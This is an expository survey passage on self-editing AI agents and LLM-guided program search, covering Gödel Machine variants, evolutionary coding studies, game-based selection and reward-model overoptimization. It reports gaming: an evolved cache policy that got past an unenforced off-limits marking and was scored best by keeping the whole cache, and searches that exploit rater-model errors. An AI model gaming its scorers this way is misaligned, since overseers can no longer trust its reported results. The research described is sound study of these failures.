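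To test whether the editing procedure had improved in general, Zhang and colleagues moved it to a task it had never worked on, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They kept each meta agent (the part that writes edits) fixed and let it make 50 new versions of a task agent. The best version made by the original meta agent typically scored 0.0. Transferring both parts of an evolved hyperagent raised the score by 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent raised it by 0.620 and transferring only the task agent raised it by 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent.

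This is good evidence that a program can improve how it improves. But the starting score was again zero because of a formatting failure, so a meta agent that had learned to check the format first would make a large gain quickly. In a longer test, where the meta agents could keep changing themselves for 200 iterations, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610. That difference could easily be chance. The earlier experience seems to have helped the search early on, but there is no clear sign that it led to a better final result.

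### Giving the editor more evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine bases each edit on one failed task. A single failure can have many explanations, some of them specific to that task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents but adds two kinds of edit that draw on more of the archive. In one, the agent compares its attempts at two different tasks and looks for a weakness that affects both. In the other, it compares its attempt at a task with an attempt, possibly successful, by an agent from another lineage. It then writes its own version of whatever the other agent did better, rather than copying that agent's code.

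The paper explains the expected benefit with a model much like the 40-bit string. Each bit stands for a feature of the agent, and a task succeeds only if all the bits it depends on are right. Suppose a failed task depends on eight bits and one of them is wrong. An editor that picks one of the eight at random has a 1 in 8 chance of finding it. If a second task fails because of the same wrong bit and shares only two bits with the first, comparing the tasks narrows the search to those two, and an editor still picking at random has a 1 in 2 chance.

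The paper proves that comparisons raise the chance of a correct repair in this model if the evidence is sound. If two failures have different causes, an editor that looks only at what they share would look in the wrong place. In the accompanying simulations, the size of the advantage is chosen by hand, so the results show how much faster a search would be if comparisons helped by that amount. When the advantage is zero, the new system does about as well as the old one.

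The experiments with real agents used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. Both systems started from the same agent and were each allowed 24 edits and 200 test attempts. The last two rows of the table show how the agents that had evolved on Polyglot performed on other benchmarks without further edits.

| Test | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
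| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

Of the experiments on agent code, this one comes closest to testing the proposal step separately. Both systems use the same model, budget and rule for choosing parents, and they differ mainly in how much the editor knows about what went wrong. The newer system also tests agents more often on tasks that others have failed, which could account for some of its advantage. That advantage is only three tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench but much larger on Polyglot, and the improvement lasts on the harder benchmarks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent, by contrast, gained 27.1 points on Polyglot but then did slightly worse than the starting agent on SWE-bench Pro.

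Removing either new kind of edit lowered the Polyglot score, to 79.7% without comparisons between tasks and 74.6% without comparisons between lines. The version without comparisons between lines could still compare tasks, yet it scored below the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 77.9%. Either comparing tasks does little on its own, or scores vary by several points from run to run. The paper acknowledges that the cost of the experiments limited the number of independent runs.

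More evidence helps only if the model can interpret it. According to the paper, a model that is strong at coding but weaker at general reasoning may improve itself less, because it has to work out from a long log why an attempt failed.

### Editing weights instead of agent code

In November 2026, Fan and colleagues applied the same approach to weights, and only the largest model, which had 27 billion weights, improved itself. They gave all four models the goal of making an edit that clearly reduced the number of answers lost to the length limit without lowering accuracy, and told them to make no edit if none achieved this.

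The largest model's best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points to 63.8% by adding 0.5 to a setting called the time-step bias in every layer of one type. One other edit in the same series of eight sessions gained 4.0 points. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the third submitted edit gained 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant, and that two earlier sessions submitted nothing. The article, which came from an automated newsroom, reports finding no independent replication as of 26 November 2026.

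Fan and colleagues emphasize that accuracy only rose over the eight sessions, as each submitted edit replaced the one before. But each session began afresh, so three different gains would come in rising order one time in six by chance. The Darwin Gödel Machine is better evidence that gains accumulate, because each agent inherits its parent's code.

The model had found and tested its repair of the damaged copy using only mathematics problems in text, but the repair also worked on problems with images. On six sets of these problems, it raised the copy's accuracy from 7.3% to 70.2%, which was 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy. An edit that suited only the practice problems would probably not have carried over so well.

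Both successes involved a fault that the model could identify, either answers that never ended or a block of corrupted values. The Rio Times describes a similar limit in work by MIT researchers, who had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of much smaller models. Astra changed 0.016% of one model's weights, which stopped its endless repetition and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra could not improve another small model that already rarely repeated itself.

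## Studies of the edits in recorded runs

Most experiments on self-editing agents compare finished versions. Several research teams have instead examined individual edits to find out whether a language model changes programs at random, toward a goal or in some other way. In most of these studies, the model edits a separate program, such as one that packs circles into a square. The findings about how the model proposes edits should largely apply to agents that edit themselves, because in designs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine a fixed language model also rewrites a program's text. But unlike a circle-packing program, an agent that edits its own prompts can change how it proposes the next edit.

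### Three hundred edits without a score

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a language model edit a program 300 times in a row and kept every valid edit. The programs steer an agent around a grid with a few simple commands, such as turning left if there is a wall ahead. The researchers ran 150 of these chains of edits, using 50 wordings of the instruction with each of three starting programs. For comparison, they ran another 150 chains with a classical mutation method, which replaces a randomly chosen part of the program with a randomly generated one.

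The researchers counted how many different programs and how many different structures each chain visited. Two programs have the same structure if they differ only in which action, direction or test fills each slot, so swapping "left" for "right" makes a new program with the same structure.

Chains of random edits visited about 270 programs and 143 structures each. The model's median chain visited about 10 structures. 87% of the model's chains visited fewer than 20, so over 93% of the edits in those chains returned to a structure the chain had already visited. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs.

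Edit size may explain part of this difference, because many prompts were for small changes, while the random method could replace most of a program at once. But it doesn't explain all the repetition. The smallest starting program has more than 100 million variants with the same structure, yet five of the prompts for small changes each produced only four different programs in 300 edits.

Small changes in a prompt's wording had large effects. A prompt that asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" produced 41 programs from the same start instead of four. When the researchers repeated four of the prompts 30 times each, a request for "exploratory modifications" averaged 269 programs and 140 structures, about as many as the random edits, while a request for "a small mutation" averaged 52 programs and 1.7 structures. An agent that rewrites its own instructions could therefore greatly widen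 or narrow its search by accident.

Results also varied across the seven models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached 225 structures, more than the random edits produced. Each model ran only once per prompt, so these comparisons are rough. The small command language is also unlike the languages that models mostly see in training, and the study measured only what the programs looked like, not what they did.

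The model had no score to aim its edits at, but the edits were far from evenly spread. In the 40-bit example, flips without selection keep the string near 20 correct bits because most strings have about that many. Here, the random edits showed that the program space was large and varied, yet the model kept returning to a few forms. Gurkan and colleagues suggest that its training data may favour these forms. If so, a program that a language model rewrites without a score drifts toward conventional forms without anyone having chosen that direction.

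### What 121 searches changed

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) studied searches that did have a score. Its dataset, EvoTrace, contains 10,672 programs from 121 runs of 100 rounds each. The runs used five language models and four evolutionary frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve). Six of the 16 tasks required mathematical constructions, and the other ten came from programming contests.

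A language model sorted the edits into nine overlapping types. On a sample of 200 edits, its labels exactly matched a human's 74.5% of the time. Changes to numerical settings were the most common type but were not among the most likely to raise the score. The odds of raising the score were 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed an outside software library as for other edits. They were 1.61 times as high for edits that made the program more efficient and 1.55 times as high for those that replaced a core part of the algorithm.

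Pelleriti and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that most gains come from a few rare types of edit. Only 104 edits, about 1% of the total, involved a library, and the paper reports that this was the one type where the check against human labels failed. Changes to numerical settings were the most common type, and they were also about a third more common among edits that set a new best score than among edits in general. Far more of the record-setting edits therefore included a change to numerical settings than a library change.

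The researchers also found that in the median run, about 30% of the lines that edits added were ones that earlier edits in the same lineage had deleted, typically five rounds before. In one run, edits changed a setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and back, then deleted and restored 0.99992 again. The main text describes the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to an appendix, the 30% also includes changes to comments or spacing and lines that differ from the deleted ones only in their numbers.

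This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Some rise is expected because deleted lines accumulate, and restoring one can be a sensible way to undo a bad edit. Even so, the score evidently didn't prevent the models from restoring deleted lines. The format of the edits may also matter. On one contest problem, restored lines with new numbers made up 20% of one model's code changes when it wrote patches, but 2% when it rewrote the whole program each time.

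The winning program was usually only a few edits away from the starting one, with a median of six generations on the mathematics tasks and four on the contest problems. Most of the other edits were on dead-end branches, but they may have helped indirectly, because these frameworks often show the model earlier programs as examples.

The researchers also checked whether a higher score on the contest problems meant a better program. They re-scored the programs from 30 combinations of framework and problem on the contest organiser's private tests. The search had selected for the public score throughout, but they reported that private scores rose in nine cases, fell in nine and stayed the same in twelve. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

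### Replaying and tuning the breakthroughs

When a model makes a good edit, it may have worked out from the current program and its results which change would help, or it may have been lucky. To investigate, Pelleriti and colleagues built EvoReplay, a tool that can rerun any step of a recorded search. They chose 36 steps and gave a model the original prompt from each step ten times.

The replays almost always produced a working program, but it was almost never the same as the original. The median replay reached 76% of the original program's score. The researchers take this to mean that the prompt makes the gain broadly reproducible, even though the exact program is a matter of chance. But the 76% is a share of the whole score, not of the gain. If the parent program had already reached 95% of the original's score, a replay that improved nothing would still reach 95%. In one of the paper's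 examples, the replays reached 96% of the original score, and the paper labels the pattern "parent-revert", which suggests that they mostly fell back to the parent program. The test therefore doesn't measure how often a model could find the same improvement twice.

The researchers also tested how much of the later progress came only from choosing better numbers. They took programs from the middle of a run, kept their structure unchanged, and adjusted about six numerical settings with Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses the scores so far to decide which values to try next. With 24 attempts per program, this improved 22 of 36 programs. In 15 cases, the researchers compared the tuned program with the best one from the full search, and it did at least as well in 13. In the most extreme case, the search had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while an intermediate program reached 0.886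 after tuning.

On the mathematics tasks, much of what the language model did late in a run was search over numbers, which a simpler optimizer does as well or better. But the optimizer could not have written the programs it tuned. The model's knowledge of code was more useful early in the run, when the structure of the program was still changing.

### Simple baselines

Evolutionary frameworks have elaborate rules for choosing parents and keeping a varied archive. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether these rules help by comparing them with two baselines. The simpler one asks a language model for many separate programs and keeps the best. The other asks for programs in batches, each time showing the model a random selection of the programs in the last batch that ran without errors. Neither baseline uses the score until it picks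 the winner.

With $20 to spend on each of nine mathematics problems, the batch method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six and the simplest method did so on four. Both baselines also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming problems. In machine-learning competitions, the batch method beat AIDE, a system designed for them, in six of ten. The mathematics comparison used a single ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so repeating it could easily change the exact counts.

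This looks like the opposite of the result in AutoML-Zero, where random search failed on the harder tasks and evolution succeeded. The difference is that AutoML-Zero's random programs were strings of arbitrary instructions, while Gideoni and colleagues drew theirs from a model that already encodes a great deal of knowledge about mathematics and programming. When individual proposals are that good, a search has less to gain from building on earlier ones.

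How people set up the problem mattered more than which method they used. One of the nine problems is to find the lowest possible bound in a mathematical inequality. With the usual formulation, every method lowered the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it.

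The paper also tested searches for better agent code, the case closest to self-rewriting. Three methods designed workflows for answering questions from a mathematics competition, using the 2024 questions to choose the best workflow and the 2025 questions to test it. Each workflow's accuracy fell by more than ten points on the 2025 questions. All of them did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer, whose accuracy fell by only about five points. The scores were so noisy that the searches had largely selected lucky workflows. When the researchers tested the most promising candidates more often before choosing, even the simplest baseline found a workflow about as good as taking the most common of ten answers.

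### A poor starting program

The baselines suggest that a language model's first attempts are often close to the best it will find. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the search starts far from a good solution. As a language model reads a text, it stores data about each token (a word or part of one) in a KV cache. The cache can grow very large, so an eviction policy decides which tokens' data to discard. The study used OpenEvolve to write such policies and scored them on a test of finding information in long texts.

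The final policy works well on this kind of task. With 88% of the cache removed, one model scored 84.6 under this policy and 69.2 under the best rival policy tested. It scored 95.8 with the full cache. But the starting program for the final search already scored about 91.2 at a slightly milder setting. The search changed two of the program's three numerical weights, one from 0.60 to 0.55 and the other from 0.25 to 0.30, and added about 0.2 points.

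The researchers wrote that starting program after earlier searches stalled, when they reviewed the literature for better signals of which tokens matter and rebuilt the program around three of them. To test whether evolution could have made this change by itself, they started again from an older program that used five other signals. In five runs of 500 rounds, no evolved program used any of the three signals from the literature, even though the interface documentation listed them. The best genuine result in the first of these runs was 73.4. Another search started from an even poorer program with one unsuitable signal, and its best candidate after 500 rounds scored 6.2.

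Poudel and colleagues conclude that evolution with a language model is a "local refiner" that doesn't discover very different kinds of program by itself. The results from the poorest starting program may overstate this limitation, because a candidate had to score at least 45 to go on to the next test, and only candidates that passed both tests could enter the archive. A candidate that raised the score from 2 to 6 would have been excluded, much as a near miss earns no credit in the needle problem.

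The model could also use the missing signals once the researchers put the signals' names into the code it was editing. One run of 500 rounds used one of them and scored 90.1. A longer run combined all three at round 1,073 and came within about half a point of the final policy. The search then lost this program when an edit elsewhere deleted the few characters that made the policy discard anything. The altered policy kept the whole cache, scored almost as well as no compression and became the new best. The researchers had marked that part of the code as off limits, but the software didn't enforce the limit.

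All these runs used a fairly small open model, and the paper acknowledges that a stronger one might explore more widely. Where the useful signals were available, selection favored them. Across 621 simple policies from 13 runs, those that gave the three signals more weight tended to score higher, and the average weight on these signals rose from the first generation to the last in every run.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

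The best-known successes of guided program search come from Google DeepMind. Its system FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, wrote programs that build cap sets. These are sets of points in a grid with no three on a line, counting lines that wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points. The previous record was 496.

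AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, can edit longer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its loop. A language model alters some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. It also showed that in 11 dimensions, 593 spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

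That last problem is the clearest exception to the success of simple methods. In the tests by Gideoni and colleagues, both baselines reached only 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its setup, so its lead doesn't measure the value of evolution alone. Novikov and colleagues (2025), who introduced the system, tested that separately by comparing it with a version that always edited the original program. That version did worse on both matrix multiplication and the sphere problem.

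Other ablations also suggest that building on earlier results helps. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that a naive baseline needed more than twice as many tests as the full system to reach the same packing of 26 circles. With 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), evolution that relied on the model's own knowledge raised the score on a molecule-prediction task from 0.791 to 0.797, all in the first generation. Adding a research step before the edits raised it to 0.815. However, Gideoni and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical theorems, on a budget of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

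These findings conflict less than they seem to. A record-setting result shows that the whole system worked, including the model, the score and the people who set up the problem, but it doesn't show which part was responsible. Such a result also doesn't require an unfamiliar kind of program. For 26 circles, AlphaEvolve's total was 2.63586 and later systems reached 2.63598, an improvement that a local refiner could make by adjusting numbers. A bias toward familiar forms helps when good solutions have those forms, and the no-free-lunch theorems imply that any search needs some bias of this kind to beat chance. But the bias hinders the search when the solution needs an ingredient that the model rarely proposes, as in the cache study.

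The need for evolution also varies with the problem. If a model can write a nearly complete solution in one attempt, sampling many attempts is enough. Gideoni and colleagues point out that in the sphere problem, a model's first answer often lists the spheres directly instead of extending known constructions, so improving an answer repeatedly can help more.

In all these systems, people supplied much of the direction before the search began. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Gideoni and colleagues describe current program search as open-ended only within limits, because it usually cannot change how the problem is formulated. In their experiments, the formulation affected the result most.

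## Steering by a game result or a rater model

In most of the searches described so far, the score came from a fixed test, such as the share of a set of programming tasks that an agent solved. For many outcomes, nobody can write such a test. People can instead score a program by playing it against the rivals it is meant to beat, or score the clarity of its explanations with a rater model, which takes the place of a human judge.

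A game result or a rater model's score can be used to select between finished versions of a program, or for gradient learning, which uses the score to calculate how to adjust every weight in a neural network. Selection works on any program, however it was changed, but gradient learning works only where a small change in a number produces a small, calculable change in the output.

### AlphaZero's loss

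DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used both methods. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that after each round of training, the new player faced the best earlier one and replaced it only if it won at least 55% of their games. The paper's own program, AlphaZero, dropped this step and continually updates a single network.

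The network takes a board position and outputs a list **p** of move probabilities and a number *v*, which estimates how the game will end. The actual result *z* is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Before each move, a search uses **p** and *v* to explore continuations, spending more time on moves that look promising. The number of times it visits each move determines a new list of probabilities, **π**, which is usually better than **p** because the search has looked ahead.

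AlphaZero plays both sides of each game and then adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖².

The squared error (*z* − *v*)² measures how badly the network predicted the result. If *v* was 0.2, the error is 0.64 if the player won and 1.44 if the player lost.

The middle term, called the cross-entropy, measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. Suppose there are two moves, and the search visited them 80% and 20% of the time. If the network gives each move 50%, the cross-entropy is 0.69. The cross-entropy is lowest, at 0.50, when the network's probabilities match the search's.

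In the last term, *θ* is the list of all the weights, ‖*θ*‖² is the sum of their squares, and *c* is a small constant. The term discourages large weights that fit peculiarities of recent games.

The computer then calculates how a slight change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss, and adjusts each weight accordingly. Suppose raising one weight by 0.01 would raise *v* by 0.005 in the position above. If the player won, the slope of the squared error with respect to that weight is −2 × (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = −0.8. With a step size of 0.01, this term raises the weight by 0.008. If the player lost, the slope is 1.2 and the weight falls by 0.012.

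Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook the 2016 version of the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, and the finished network played 100 games against that version without losing any. AlphaZero needed 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games.

AlphaZero changes its own weights, but training doesn't alter its search algorithm, network architecture or loss function, which people wrote. The rules of the game determine the result, *z*, and changing the weights can't change those rules.

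### Which move, and which edit, deserves the credit

The credit assignment problem is working out which of many earlier choices caused a result. *Diversifying AI* (2023) notes that in AlphaZero's chess, the reward is zero in every position before the last. A long game may contain more than a hundred moves, but its result is only a win, a draw or a loss, which carries at most 1.6 bits of information. Turing's remark that very little information reaches a pupil taught by rewards and punishments applies here.

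Suppose a player has an even game until move 60, then blunders and loses. The squared error pushes the estimate for every earlier position towards a loss, even where the player did well. But positions like the one at move 20 also occur in many games that the player wins, so their estimates average out near zero. Positions like the one just after the blunder nearly always lead to defeat, so their estimates fall towards −1. Later searches get a low *v* for the position after the blunder and visit the move less often. The cross-entropy then trains the network to give that move a lower probability. AlphaZero can therefore use one result per game to adjust its choice of individual moves, but it needs a great many games to do so. AlphaGo Zero is trained similarly, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), each update uses positions drawn at random from all the games of the most recent rounds.

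A program that edits its own code has no gradient to follow. Deleting one character may change nothing or stop the program from running, and a character can't be partly deleted. If the program makes 20 edits and then wins a game, the win is weak evidence that the edits helped overall and almost no evidence about any single edit, and some of them may have made the program worse.

### How many games it takes

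Even with a single edit, one game proves little. Suppose games have no draws and an edited program truly wins 55% of its games against the old version. Over *n* games, the share of wins varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√*n*. To have only a 5% chance of accepting an edit that makes no difference, the tester must require a share at least 1.645 standard deviations above 50%. To have an 80% chance of accepting the real improvement, that threshold must also lie 0.84 standard deviations below 55%. The gap of 0.05 therefore has to cover about 2.49 standard deviations:

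0.05 = 2.49 × 0.5/√*n*, which gives *n* ≈ 620.

Detecting an edit that raises the win rate from 50% to only 51% takes about 15,500 games, 25 times as many as detecting one that raises it to 55%. AlphaGo Zero tested each new player against the current best over 400 games, with a passing threshold of 55%. A new player of equal strength would pass about one time in 50, and one whose true win rate was exactly 55% would fail about half the time.

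Testing many versions in only a few games each makes the best one look stronger than it is. If 100 versions are all as good as the opponent and each plays 50 games, the standard deviation of each version's share of wins is about 7 percentage points. The best of the 100 results lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the top version will win about 68% of its games, but it would win only about half in a second match. If one of the 100 had a true win rate of 55%, it would still have only about a 5% chance of coming top.

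Stockfish's developers face this problem whenever someone proposes a change to its code. Their testing system, described in Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, uses a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. A simple version starts with a ratio of 1 and multiplies it by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 after each win and by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 after each loss. Each factor is the probability of that result if the change makes the program a 55% winner, divided by its probability if the change does nothing. The tester accepts the change when the ratio reaches 16 and rejects it when the ratio falls to about 0.21. These limits give roughly the same error rates as before, but the test takes an average of about 380 games if the program is a 55% winner and 270 if it is only equal.

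Stockfish's real test also scores games in pairs, so each pair has five possible results, from two losses to two wins. Scoring in pairs saves a good deal of computing compared with counting the wins, draws and losses of single games.

Testers can also use one set of games to test many edits. Testing 20 edits separately at 620 games each takes 12,400 games. Alternatively, each game can use a version with a random half of the edits, against the same well-matched opponent. The tester then compares the games that included a given edit with those that did not. Detecting a five-point difference this way takes about 2,500 games in total for all 20 edits. About one useless edit in 20 will still pass by luck. The method also assumes that edits help independently, which is often untrue of code. In Avida, 35 instructions had to be in place together before a program could perform EQU.

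For numerical settings, Stockfish uses a related method called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation. Two versions of the program play each other, one with every setting shifted up or down at random and the other with the opposite shifts. Each setting then moves slightly towards the better version's value. Most of the movement after any one match is noise, but the noise tends to cancel over many matches. The method therefore estimates the slope of playing strength with respect to each setting from match results alone.

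### Core War

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells with one instruction in each. The last warrior running wins. The memory doesn't separate code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its own instructions or its opponents'. A common attack is to place an instruction that kills any process that tries to execute it.

In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote new warriors and edited existing ones. Its instructions included a manual for the warriors' programming language and a request for changes that could improve performance. The model was not given battle results, which the system used only to choose which warriors to keep. Any aim the search had beyond the model's general knowledge of good code therefore came from selection.

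The score rewards a warrior for surviving a little longer or killing a little sooner, even if the winner stays the same. In a battle among *N* warriors that lasts *T* steps, the living warriors share *N*/*T* points at each step. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the survivor scores 1.5. The archive is a grid that sorts warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and a new warrior competes for a place only with the one already in its cell. The search did worse when all warriors shared a single cell.

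The researchers first ran a separate search against each of 294 warriors written by people. A warrior that the model wrote without any search beat 1.7% of the human warriors on average. Together, the evolved warriors could beat 89.1% of them, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% on average. Selection had produced warriors suited to beating the particular opponent used to score them.

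In a second experiment, each new warrior had to fight all the champions of earlier rounds. Across 96 runs, the champions became better at beating or tying with human-written warriors that had played no part in the search. One of the best champions beat 80% of them. When the latest champion is the only opponent, a search can keep producing warriors that beat it but lose to an earlier one, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. There were 77% fewer of these circular results when warriors faced up to ten earlier champions than when they faced only the latest.

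Warriors from different runs also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed just as varied. The trend was weak and appeared only across many runs, but it suggests that selection by battle results favored a common way of fighting without much constraining the code that produced it.

The experiment did not test random edits, so it does not measure how much the language model's proposals helped. Kumar and colleagues expect random edits to be far slower, because most of them break a warrior. Warriors may overwrite their own code in battle, but a separate language model, which stays fixed, writes the next generation.

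### Letting the model read the results

In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), two language models each maintain a program that plays a game such as poker or simulated tank combat. In each round, the models edit their programs and the programs compete. Both models then receive the results and logs before the next round. The researchers ran 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each, with eight models and six games.

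The models often gave reasons for a defeat that the logs did not support, and changed code without checking whether the change helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall, but less than a third of rounds after one loss and less than 15% after five losses in a row.

Yang and colleagues take these figures as a sign that models cannot rethink a failing strategy, but part of the fall after a loss may occur because losses are more common against strong opponents. Suppose a model never changes its program, and wins 95% of rounds against half its opponents and 45% against the others. It wins 70% of rounds overall, but after a loss it wins the next round against the same opponent only 49% of the time. Separating this effect from a failure to rethink strategy would take a comparison with unedited programs.

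The design also carries every program over to the next round, whether it won or lost, so a bad edit stays until the model finds and removes it. The Darwin Gödel Machine made almost no progress when it worked in a similar way, always editing the latest working version. Digital Red Queen instead withholds the results from the model but uses them to decide what to keep. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to compare directly, but a system could both show the model the results and use them to decide what to keep.

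More information did not reliably help either. When three models were allowed to read their opponents' code in Core War, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 99.3% of rounds and its win rate fell by 1.8 points, while GPT-5 did so in 12.8% and its win rate rose by 7.8 points. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may well read logs better.

Improvement is hard to measure when the opponents are improving too, because a program can get better and still lose more. *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) therefore plays each version against every version from every round, and repeats matches to reduce the effect of luck. It measures improvement as the slope of a line fitted to an agent's results over up to four rounds. The agents that wrote the best first programs did not always improve the most. Agents also received their rivals' code, but they struggled to learn from it and from their own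 mistakes at the same time.

### Training a rater model

A rater model gets its scores from comparisons. People look at two outputs, A and B, and say which they prefer. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that each output has a hidden score *r* and that

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if they differ by 1, and 88% if they differ by 2. Chess ratings use the same curve with a different scale. According to *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75%.

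The rater is usually a language model with an extra part that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its weights to lower −log P, where P is the probability the rater gives to the choice people made. Suppose the rater scores A 0.5 above B, and people preferred A. The rater gave that choice a probability of 62%, so training pushes A's score up and B's down with a strength of 0.38, the probability it gave to B. If A had been 3 points ahead, the strength would be only 0.05. The rater therefore learns mostly from the comparisons it predicts badly.

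The trained rater can rank edits that nobody has judged. If the outputs of three edited versions score 1.2, 0.7 and −0.3, the rater predicts that people would prefer the first to the second 62% of the time and to the third 82% of the time. A selection rule keeps the first version. A training method can instead use the scores as rewards to adjust the weights of the model that produced the outputs.

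Only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the comparisons cannot show whether even the best version is good enough. A single number per output also cannot represent circular preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A equally often, the best-fitting scores are the same for all three.

### When a higher rating means a worse result

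A rater trained on a limited number of comparisons has errors, and a search for high scores will find them. This is called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they used a large rater model in place of people and treated its scores as the true scores. They trained smaller raters on its choices, searched for outputs that the smaller raters scored highly, and then checked the large model's scores for those outputs.

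The simplest search is best-of-*n* choice, which generates *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest rating. A standard measure of how far this shifts the outputs from what the model normally produces is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as its square root, the true score of the chosen output followed the formula

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*).

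Here *α* reflects how well the rater tracks the true score at first, and *β* how quickly the search starts to exploit its errors. Both depend on the rater. The true score rises until *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and then falls, while the rating keeps rising. With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Outputs to choose from | *d* | True score of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
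| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 outputs gives a worse result than choosing from 10. There is some evidence that the formula can predict new results, since the researchers chose it using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000.

When they trained the model on the ratings instead, the true score followed *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), which peaks at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1). Each training step starts from the result of the last one, so the model can move much further from its starting point than best-of-*n* choice does. A program that builds each edit on the previous one may also drift this way and produce outputs quite unlike any that the rater's comparisons covered.

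Simple noise explains part of the effect. If a rating equals the true score plus an independent error, and both vary equally, half of any high rating is error on average. In general the real share is

Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(error)).

In the extreme case of the 100 equal players above, the true scores don't vary and the whole lead is error. But this kind of noise only makes the gain smaller than it looks and never makes the true score fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must also be happening. A likely cause is that raters make larger errors on unusual outputs, which a long search finds.

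Larger rater models and more comparisons both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, raters of every size did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model, which is a popular precaution, only had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the true score at any given distance from that model.

### What later studies add

Some methods skip the separate rater and train a language model directly on the comparisons. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for training on ratings fits these methods too. The paper measured quality using GPT-4 as an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare outputs. Smaller models were more likely to rely on a simple feature such as length. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

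A prompted judge is easy to aim because people describe what they want in words, without having to supply comparisons, but its errors are harder to estimate in advance. The 2024 study used the judge only to measure results, not to train the models. If the models had trained on its verdicts, we would expect the same rise and fall, since a search for high scores exploits errors whatever caused them, though *α* and *β* might be very different.

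Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, true scores follow a bell curve. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence, the gain over the original model grows roughly as

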